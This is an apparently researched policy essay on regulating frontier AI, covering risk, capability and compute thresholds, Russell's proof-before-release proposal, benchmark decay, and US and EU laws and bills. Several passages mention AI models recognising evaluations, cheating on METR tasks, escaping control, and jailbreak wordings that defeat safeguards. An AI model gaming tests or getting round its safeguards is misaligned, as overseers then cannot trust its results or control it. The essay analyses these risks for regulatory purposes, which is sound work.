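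Many owners could not recover their losses from the people responsible. Several large builders went into receivership as the repair bills approached. Certifiers needed insurance to work, but insurers stopped offering it, and the second-largest certifying firm in Auckland had to close. Owners sued the councils, which still had money. Under New Zealand law, a council that was only partly at fault could be liable for the whole award if the other defendants were insolvent. Owners generally had to sue within ten years of the faulty work, even if the leak appeared only in the ninth year.

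The Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based code but changed who checked buildings and who was responsible for them. It abolished the Building Industry Authority and gave its work to a government department. It required councils to be accredited before they could approve construction, and it ended the system of private certifiers. It also created a licensing scheme for builders and designers and added warranties to contracts for new homes. These changes fit the conclusions of two official inquiries, which had criticised how the system worked but not the principle of performance-based regulation.

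May argues that the leaks would probably have occurred under the old rules too, but that officials would have noticed and dealt with them before they became a crisis. He points to Vancouver, where regulators suspended similar walls until they updated the building code. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because leaking flats in and around Vancouver also became a crisis, costing an estimated C$4 billion, even though Canada's building code was more prescriptive.

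Official guidance in New Zealand also made matters worse. In 1998 the Building Industry Authority accepted untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet, for wall frames. Builders who followed the guidance did not have to prove separately that the wood would last, so in this respect the guidance worked like a design standard. A prescriptive code that kept treated wood and required a drained gap behind the outer wall would have prevented much of the damage, but the officials who approved untreated pine might have allowed it in a prescriptive code too.

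### Foreseeable tests, remote measures and late harm

A company can adjust its product to a test more easily if it knows the exact conditions in advance. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, because the official test took place with it off. Secret tests would make this harder, but companies need to know what the law requires, and an outsider cannot check a secret result. A regulator can instead publish the limit and the range of possible conditions, then choose the conditions for each test at random. This would have defeated software that looked for seven known test schedules. It would be less useful against software that can detect the test rollers, or against an AI model that can recognise any kind of evaluation.

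The visibility of a harm partly determines how quickly regulators discover that a measured result no longer reflects it. Investigators could see that an air bag had killed a child in a minor crash, but no doctor could trace a patient's asthma attack to a particular Volkswagen. If victims cannot identify what injured them, a regulator that waits for complaints may never receive one, so it has to compare test results with real use itself or pay others to do so. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* proposes a seven-step method that lets governments and outside groups look for suspicious changes in a car's emissions without access to its code.

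When harm appears years later, even a rule with severe penalties may have little effect because the company may no longer exist. A developer in Auckland could set up a company to build one block of flats and close it after selling the last flat. A regulator could require the company to pay for long-term insurance or deposit money before the sale, if somebody can estimate the likely cost of repairs. A design standard depends less on finding someone to pay later, because an inspector can reject a wall that doesn't meet the standard before anyone moves in, but it protects the buyer only if the prescribed wall works.

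## Whether AI risk can be held to a numerical threshold

A numerical limit on AI risk has to apply to an estimate of the harm, or to something that a developer can measure beforehand and that tends to accompany harm. Regulators discovered the faults in their air-bag test when people died in minor crashes, but they cannot wait for an epidemic to find out whether their test of an AI model was good enough.

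### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A government might, for example, forbid any model that raises the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic by more than 1 in 1,000. A capability threshold requires the developer to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule.

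| | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Developers know the figure before training starts | It is a poor guide to what the model can do |
| **Capability threshold** | Evaluators can test the model directly | It leaves out who will use the model and how well others can defend themselves |
| **Risk threshold** | It concerns the harm itself | Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably |

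Compute is only a crude guide to danger, because training a model on weather records could take as much computing power as training one on virology papers. Capability is a better guide, but a model that can explain how to grow a virus is less dangerous if only vetted hospital laboratories can use it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They think risk thresholds are the best basis for decisions in theory, but that no one can rely on them yet.

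Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted capability thresholds by 2024. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

### Arguments for and against a risk threshold

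A limit on risk puts different dangers on one scale. Suppose a developer's safeguards leave an expected 5 deaths a year from cyberattacks and 500 from biological weapons. Moving some of the safety budget to biology would probably save lives. A developer that used only capability thresholds might never notice this, because the ability to find software flaws and the ability to design pathogens have no common unit of measurement. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could get the same benefit by estimating the risks without setting a limit.

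A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. If it has to set a numerical limit before estimating the risk, it loses that option but gains a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by dividing the work among several assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much the model helps with the initial idea, while others look at acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This would not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If the company multiplied five figures together and each was 20% too low, the result would be only about a third of what it should be.

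Like other performance standards, a risk threshold also lets developers change their safeguards without waiting for a new rule. But the regulator has to examine the reasoning behind each estimate, and Koessler and colleagues think it may have to produce its own estimates.

A main argument against AI risk thresholds is that risk estimates are very unreliable. Nuclear engineers can start from the failure records of pumps and valves, but there have been few serious AI incidents, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Estimates therefore depend mostly on expert opinion and on models of how harm might happen. Some harms may also happen in ways nobody has thought of.

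Another objection is that AI is like electricity, whose suppliers are not responsible for everything their customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that the regulator can specify which harms count. They think a limit on developers is easiest to justify when a single event could do great damage and no other company has adapted the model, because nobody else can then be held responsible.

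How strict a risk limit is depends on which harms it counts and over what period. American regulators once set three separate limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, covering explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If an AI regulator applied one fixed limit to each category of harm, a developer could divide biological attacks into more categories and accept more risk overall. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes three years to build.

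Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The first step is to set an acceptable level of risk and map how a model could lead to harm. The next is to identify the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that level, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Evaluators can then test each new model for that capability, which is easier than estimating the risk again each time.

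They would not base the decision on a number alone while estimates remain so uncertain. Exceeding the limit might oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. A company might also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given the estimates, if it has good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability is very useful. In a binding standard, someone other than the developer would have to judge those reasons, or the limit would bind only developers that agreed with it.

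### How the number of attempts changes the result

A simple formula for the misuse of a model is:

Added yearly risk = attempts × rise in success rate × share not blocked by safeguards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to start an epidemic. Each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without the model and a 3-in-10,000 chance with it, so the rise is 2 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.0002 = 0.004 to the yearly risk. If the limit is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, safeguards must block three-quarters of this. The answer is very different if the number of attempts is ten times higher or lower:

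| Attempts per year | Added risk without safeguards | Share that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.4 in 1,000 | None |
| **20** | 4 in 1,000 | 75% |
| **200** | 40 in 1,000 | 97.5% |

Safeguards that block 90% of misuse attempts would be more than good enough for 20 attempts but far too weak for 200. Whether a developer may release the same model with the same safeguards can therefore depend entirely on an uncertain estimate of how many attempts there will be.

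With safeguards that block 90%, the added risk reaches the limit at 50 attempts, so the regulator would only need to know whether there are more or fewer than 50. But people who plan such attacks keep them secret, and many give up without anyone noticing. A new model could also encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rose from 20 to 60 a year and every group used the model without restriction, the total risk would rise from 0.002 to 0.018. That increase of 0.016 is four times what the formula gives for 20 attempts.

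The success rates are also hard to measure. Even if researchers could design a harmless imitation of the whole task, they would need nearly 80,000 volunteers using the model and as many working without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 1 to 3 in 10,000. In practice, they have to test parts of the task, where success is more common, and infer the effect on the whole.

### Marginal risk

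In the example with 20 attempts, the yearly risk without the model is already 0.002, twice the limit, so a limit on total risk would forbid even a harmless model. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase that a model causes (its marginal risk). They would express this limit in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The risk of a model escaping human control did not exist before AI, so all of it counts toward the limit.

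A developer can make its marginal risk look smaller by choosing a convenient baseline. It might compare its model with a world without AI, with its own previous model, or with the models its competitors already sell. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each raises the success rate by 0.5 in 10,000 over the one before. With 20 attempts, each model adds 0.001, so all five meet the limit even though together they add 0.005.

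Measuring every model against a world without AI would avoid this, but the first developer would use up the whole risk allowance. A regulator could divide the allowance among developers in advance, as British officials divided Concorde's among 100 possible failures, but it would have to guess how many developers there would be.

There is a reasonable case for comparing a model with its competitors, since withholding it prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one. Koessler and colleagues are more worried about developers that also count models they expect competitors to release, because each company could then be reckless on the expectation that others will be. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken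 standards across the industry.

### Russell's demand for proof before release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, would require developers to show that the chance of human extinction was below a set limit before they released a model. Whitworth (2025) quotes his reasoning in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, Russell said, "an acceptable chance of extinction has got to be one in 100 million" or even one in a billion.

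In written evidence to the US Senate, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell argued that AI providers should have to demonstrate that their products meet safety criteria before selling them, as providers of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines do. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. In September 2026, asked about proposals to slow AI development, he told NDTV that a change of speed was the wrong way to think about it (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). He wants "a barrier across the track" that a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system is safe.

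Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million depends on the nuclear limit he starts from. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives that limit as 1 in a million, and Russell's limit for extinction is ten to a hundred times stricter. The American goal for severe damage to a reactor's core is looser, at 1 in 10,000. A limit ten to a hundred times stricter than that goal would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

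Russell's limit looks strict by some comparisons and lenient by others. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-100-million yearly chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. For any one person, the risk is a hundredth of what British nuclear inspectors consider broadly acceptable. But regulators are often stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths that range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Russell's limit for the death of everyone is a thousand times higher than the strictest of these, and it includes no separate allowance for the generations who would never be born.

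Russell thinks the industry far exceeds his limit, though his estimates of the excess have varied. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In February 2026 he spoke of "a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He was comparing a yearly limit with executives' and engineers' guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, which usually cover no set period and no particular model. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, gives a figure that is easier to compare, a risk of more than 10% over the next decade. Spread evenly, 10% would be about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. In the same article Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". He may be right, but Russell's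 rule does not depend on them, because it would stop any developer that could not show the risk was low enough.

One objection to a numerical risk threshold is that it amounts to a ban. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a webinar summary, reports Russell's account of the companies' position, which is that governments should not impose any requirement on risk because the companies do not know how to comply with one. He answered that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He compared the developers to an airline that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people, and the airline tells the regulator that it cannot guarantee anything because it does not know how birds work.

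Russell therefore accepts that his rule might stop companies from building AI as they do now. He suggested at the webinar that training an enormous model that nobody understands may be the wrong method. He does not think safe superintelligence is impossible, but he told Whitworth that the path to it is long, narrow and difficult, and that the industry is not on it. With this answer, he concedes most of the objection to anyone who expects AI to bring better medicines soon.

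His comparison with aeroplanes also has a weakness. Aviation regulators approve flight software on evidence of careful development, because nobody can prove that it meets their failure limit. A rule that demanded proof from AI developers would be stricter than the one for aircraft. But aircraft engineers can trace each line of their code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a large language model.

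Another difficulty is that an argument for very low risk may itself contain a mistake, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) pointed out in discussing fears about a particle accelerator. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the true risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million. This is ten times Russell's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so making the calculated figure smaller would not help. To meet the limit, the developer would need independent checks that reduced the chance of a serious mistake to about 1 in 10,000.

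The rule would also need a way to identify the models it covers. Russell told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that could cause extinction. He told AFP in 2026 that existential fears are not about current systems. If the rule covered every model, it could keep useful and fairly harmless ones off the market because their developers could not prove that the risk was below one in 100 million. If it covered only dangerous models, officials would have to identify them by a compute or capability threshold.

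Russell relies only partly on the number. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI, and said developers should be allowed to build human-level AI only once there was a safe method that scientists found convincing and the public broadly accepted. In his Senate evidence, he also proposed simpler requirements, such as that a system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to be taken off the market immediately. Inspectors could enforce these rules without estimating the chance of extinction, but he acknowledged that a system could obey all of them and still be dangerous.

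### What developers have committed to

Developers' own safety frameworks are far from setting a numerical limit on risk. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the frameworks' thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could check.

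A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%. It could score 75% on governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risk. The lack of such methods could excuse a poor estimate, but it is a weaker excuse for not stating a limit, because a company can say it would accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an epidemic even if it can't yet measure that chance.

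The scores cover what companies have published, not what they do. A company could publish a vague framework but have strict private rules, or publish a detailed framework and ignore it. The scoring also required judgement, and three of the researchers had helped write the model framework that the criteria were based on. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score may be out of date.

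*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines why such gaps exist. Most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems. Some problems remain open because scientists disagree, some because new AI practices conflict with established risk management, and some because companies fail to do what experts already agree on. More research might settle the scientific disagreements, but it would not make companies follow existing expert advice.

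Ziosi and colleagues give the example of misuse. Methods for anticipating it are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. This matters for a numerical limit because a developer that has listed only half of the dangerous uses will estimate the risk from only that half. Estimates of marginal risk have a similar gap, because a developer can calculate quite precisely how much risk its model adds over a competitor's and still not know how much the industry as a whole has added.

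### What tests can establish

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems, but only if the tests are sound. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why benchmarks lose value over time. A question distinguishes best between leading models when its difficulty is close to what they can manage. Once every model answers it correctly, it no longer helps compare them. It also becomes less useful if it has leaked into the training data or developers have tuned their models to that type of question.

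A mathematical model of benchmark validity calculates each question's value by multiplying two terms. One is largest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and the other is 1 − z, where z runs from 0 for an unexposed question to 1 for a fully exposed one. A question of ideal difficulty with z at 0.8 therefore keeps only a fifth of its value. The benchmark's validity is the sum of these values, and halving it quadruples the variance of the random error in the scores. New questions also become more expensive, because only a few experts can write problems that the best models find hard.

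Esposito and Zhang mostly discuss comparing models, but a test that is no longer informative causes a particular problem for a safety threshold. A developer can use a virology test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the developer must either find a harder test or treat the model as dangerous. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly, while publishing the procedure for writing and scoring them. This would also make it harder to prepare a model for one known test, as Volkswagen did with its cars for emissions tests.

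Even a fresh test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Thousands of ordinary games had not revealed this weakness, which the group found by searching for weaknesses.

People who want to misuse a model also look for weaknesses. A safeguard might refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests in a test, yet fail every time for someone who has found a wording that gets around it, and that person can post the wording online. Unlike the failure rate of a valve, which is roughly fixed, the "share not blocked" in the earlier formula can therefore rise from almost zero to almost 100% in a day.

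The way a test is scored can also change the result by more than any plausible safety margin. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. Whether the model had crossed a 40-hour capability threshold would therefore depend on how cheating was treated. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but getting around a test may itself be a dangerous ability, particularly if the concern is that the model will escape control.

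### Regulation without a numerical limit

Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum think AI varies too much and changes too fast for fixed limits. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), they argue for management-based regulation, in which each developer plans against its own risks. They compare fixed rules to a guardrail, which suits a road whose course never changes, and management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only if someone holds it. They therefore also want continuing human oversight. Management-based regulation also suits AI under Coglianese and Lazer's guide, because the harm from AI is hard to measure and the technology keeps changing.

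A rule requiring developers to write and follow their own risk plans could apply immediately, because a regulator can require a plan before anyone knows how to measure the risk. But it would not set a common level of safety. One developer might plan for a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic and another for 1 in 100,000, and both could follow their plans.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deeper problem, that rules of this type assume a company can foresee and control its risks. An AI agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal, so it may do things that nobody planned for. The research, which Microsoft funded, mainly concerns companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, but developers have the same difficulty. Reed and colleagues also expect supervision after the event to become ineffective. The break-in at Hugging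 Face partly supports this, since OpenAI did not notice it for about a week. A plan can still include monitoring that stops an agent when it acts unexpectedly, but the monitoring has to work in minutes.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose starting with broad principles and making them more specific over time. A principle might state that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities by a set procedure. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage developers to follow them mechanically. Schuett and colleagues favor starting with principles because experts still understand the risks poorly and developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Regulators would closely monitor how developers followed the principles and urgently build up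 their own expertise. As good practices emerged, regulators could turn them into rules.

This approach gives up predictability, particularly in the early years. A developer might not know whether its safeguards were good enough until an official told it, and that official would in effect decide the acceptable level of risk. The approach also requires close supervision. New Zealand's building code stated broad outcomes too, but many of the people who checked compliance had little training or guidance. If a government passed the principles but postponed spending on experts, AI developers would interpret the principles for themselves.

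A government could also combine these approaches with a published risk threshold that did not bind developers directly. Each developer would have to estimate its risk, compare it with the threshold, and explain the estimate in its safety plan. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way. The government would give up the power to punish a developer merely for exceeding the threshold, but developers would have less reason to hide high estimates. Officials could also compare the estimates with later incidents to learn which estimation methods deserve more trust.

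## What current AI laws and bills require

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 sets a maximum allowed probability of catastrophe. The American ones define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or amount of damage, and require large developers to write and follow a safety framework. They are mostly management-based rules, so a developer can comply by following a poor framework. The laws and bills differ mainly in who, if anyone, can reject the framework.

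### Who performs the four tasks

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and its requirement for outside audits starts in 2028.

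Congress has passed nothing comparable. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint the advocacy group ARI published in August, would have the government set the standards itself. Senator Cantwell's October framework is still an outline.

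| | Acceptable risk | Methods | Checking | Enforcing | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** (in force) | Developer proposes, Commission can object | Developer | Developer, outside evaluators and Commission | Commission | Management-based, with a general duty to reduce risk |
| **California SB 53** (in force) | Developer | Developer | Developer; outside checks optional | State | Management-based |
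| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer; outside checks optional | State | Management-based |
| **Illinois SB 315** (enacted; audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Outside auditors | State | Management-based |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Congress sets a loose test, licensed verifiers apply it | Developer | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Federal and state governments | Management-based, with a loose performance standard |
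| **ARI blueprint** (proposal) | Federal regulator | Developer, within federal minimum standards | Federal examiners, later joined by licensed verifiers | Federal government | Management-based, with public minimum standards |
| **Cantwell framework** (outline) | NIST | Not yet clear | Independent auditors | Federal government | Not yet clear |

Under the European law, a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. The Act does not state how much risk may remain, and neither does the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply. Each signatory to the Code defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, mostly as levels of model capability,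 and justifies them to the Commission's AI Office.

The Act itself requires developers to reduce risk, so the Commission could decide that a developer's criteria were too lax. It could then demand more safeguards and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide sales. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds it.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The framework must describe the thresholds that the developer itself uses to recognise a dangerous model, and the law doesn't let officials reject a framework for being too weak. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its framework, fails to publish it, hides a serious incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

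New York came closer to setting a standard for the plans themselves. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, required protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if the developer carried them out. This was a loose performance standard, and a court could have found that a weak plan violated it. Legislators later amended the Act to follow California's approach, and the newer text published by the Senate uses California's term, "catastrophic risk".

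According to CSIS, New York's legislators also removed mandatory outside checks from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, while California's added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but took them out of the final text. Only Illinois kept them. Two separate California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with verifiers and auditors, but neither sets a level of risk that developers must meet.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

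The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its duties increase with the size of the company:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **All frontier developers** | Any | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| **Large** | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
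| **Very large** | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The verifiers, called independent verification organisations, would be private bodies licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. An applicant would have to explain how it planned to assess developers and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so they would have less to lose from being lenient. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the first one with room for clients was licensed.

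Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the strongest proposal Congress has produced on the risks of frontier AI. He likes that it leaves technical judgements to specialists who can change their methods without a new law. But he points out that a company counts as very large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A research company that hasn't sold anything could therefore spend well over $10 billion without needing a licensed verifier. King would apply the top tier to a company that exceeded either limit.

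He also objects that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of them will fall outside the law. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities. Its blueprint would cover any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, regardless of revenue.

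Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control over a model, but the 72 hours would not have started until OpenAI noticed it, about a week later.

### Severity without likelihood

The American laws and bills define severity in similar terms. SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill use the same thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident, so ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not count.

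Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act states how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so developers could set very different thresholds. Signatories of the European code must estimate both the probability and the severity of a risk, but they may express the estimate in words and decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. ARI's blueprint would base thresholds on the results of model tests, not on probabilities of harm. Cantwell's outline leaves the question to NIST.

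The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a public test of acceptable risk. Under the bill, a very large developer's safeguards would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The verifier would have to consider likelihood, but the bill would not set a limit.

A model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $100 billion. If a test weighs that loss against the model's anticipated benefits, the model passes with benefits of $200 billion and fails with benefits of $50 billion, although people outside the company face the same danger in both cases. The most useful models on the market could therefore also be the most dangerous. Benefits to customers would offset harm to people who never use the model, and the estimate of benefits might be as uncertain as the estimate of risk.

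The test could also excuse a developer from taking precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. The $2 billion safeguard in the earlier example would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so both Judge Hand's test and a British nuclear inspector would require it. But the model with $200 billion of benefits would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without it.

The under secretary might be able to set something stricter. The bill would give this official 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and these would have to cover the thresholds that developers use. The official might try to specify the thresholds, or might require only that each framework contain some. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rule-making power as "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors expected the official to leave the choice of thresholds to developers.

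### A careless developer with a weak plan

An invented company illustrates the difference between enforcing a developer's plan and enforcing a public standard. The company tests whether its models help untrained volunteers through a harmless ten-step imitation of growing a dangerous virus. Most specialists would want extra safeguards for any model that gets volunteers through three steps, but the company's framework requires them only at nine. Its newest model gets volunteers through six, and the company releases it without the safeguards, as its framework allows. Over the past three years, the company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI.

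The company has not violated SB 53, because it published a framework with a threshold, tested the model against it and acted on the result. Customers and journalists can criticize the framework, but the attorney general has no violation to take to court. If the company had set its threshold at three steps and then released the model anyway, it could have faced a penalty. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, as does the FTC's power over broken promises. An Illinois auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its framework would also have no violation to report.

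Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would pass its yearly compliance audit for the same reason. But because it is very large, it would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework was good enough. If the verifier reported that it was not and recommended a threshold of three steps, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The verifier would then have a week to give its opinion of that answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the under secretary a summary and publish the report with sensitive details removed.

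The company could answer that it would reconsider the threshold next year. The verifier would presumably call this inadequate, and the public could read about it. But the bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day apply only if a company fails to hire a verifier, give it access, answer it or publish its report, not if the company does all of this and remains unsafe. Bad publicity might still change the company's mind, since customers and insurers could rely on the verifier's independent judgement.

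The commerce secretary could also stop the model with an emergency order if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Breaking the order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill leaves unclear how often the secretary could use this power. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which itself means only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a dangerous model on sale today presents an imminent risk even if no attack is likely for years, so the secretary could act against the careless company immediately. A secretary who thought "imminent" meant that an attack was about to happen would not act.

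Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator might require extra safeguards from any developer whose model helped volunteers complete three steps. Federal examiners would then compare the company's weak framework with this minimum and find that it fell short. The government could penalise the company for this, even if the company had followed its framework fully. While the government and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or release would normally be halted.

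| | Weak plan, which the developer follows | Strict plan, which the developer breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **FRONTIER Act, very large developer** | Critical report, but no penalty unless the secretary issues an order and the developer breaks it | Up to $1 million a day |
| **FRONTIER Act, large developer** | As above, but without the verifier's report | Up to $1 million a day |
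| **ARI blueprint** | Penalty, and possibly a halt | Penalty |

How well ARI's blueprint protected the public would depend on the standards the regulator wrote. Developers would file their frameworks before the regulator first revised the minimum standards, and the regulator would use their published commitments as one source for the revision. If most developers had chosen nine steps, officials might hesitate to set a stricter standard of three. ARI tries to prevent this by giving the regulator the final decision and forbidding it to lower safety margins later. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

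ARI and King disagree about who should judge whether a framework is adequate. King expects competition between verifiers to attract talented specialists and reward good work. ARI replies that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet, and that judging adequacy is a matter of public policy that the government should never delegate. Under ARI's blueprint, private verifiers could eventually check whether developers followed their frameworks, and the government would choose one of the two verifiers for each type of risk. This would reduce the pressure on verifiers to please their clients, but the government would need many more experts.

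### Emergency powers

The administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 help explain why both proposals contain detailed rules for emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. The secretary would have to give reasons, state what would end the restriction and inform Congress within three days. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to restrict a model under other laws.

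The FRONTIER Act would give a developer little protection at first. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the secretary would choose the hearing officer. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Under ARI's blueprint, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. ARI's version better protects a company from a secretary who wants to punish it for its politics, but the FRONTIER Act gives the government more time to understand a danger before it has to prove its case.

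### Whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling

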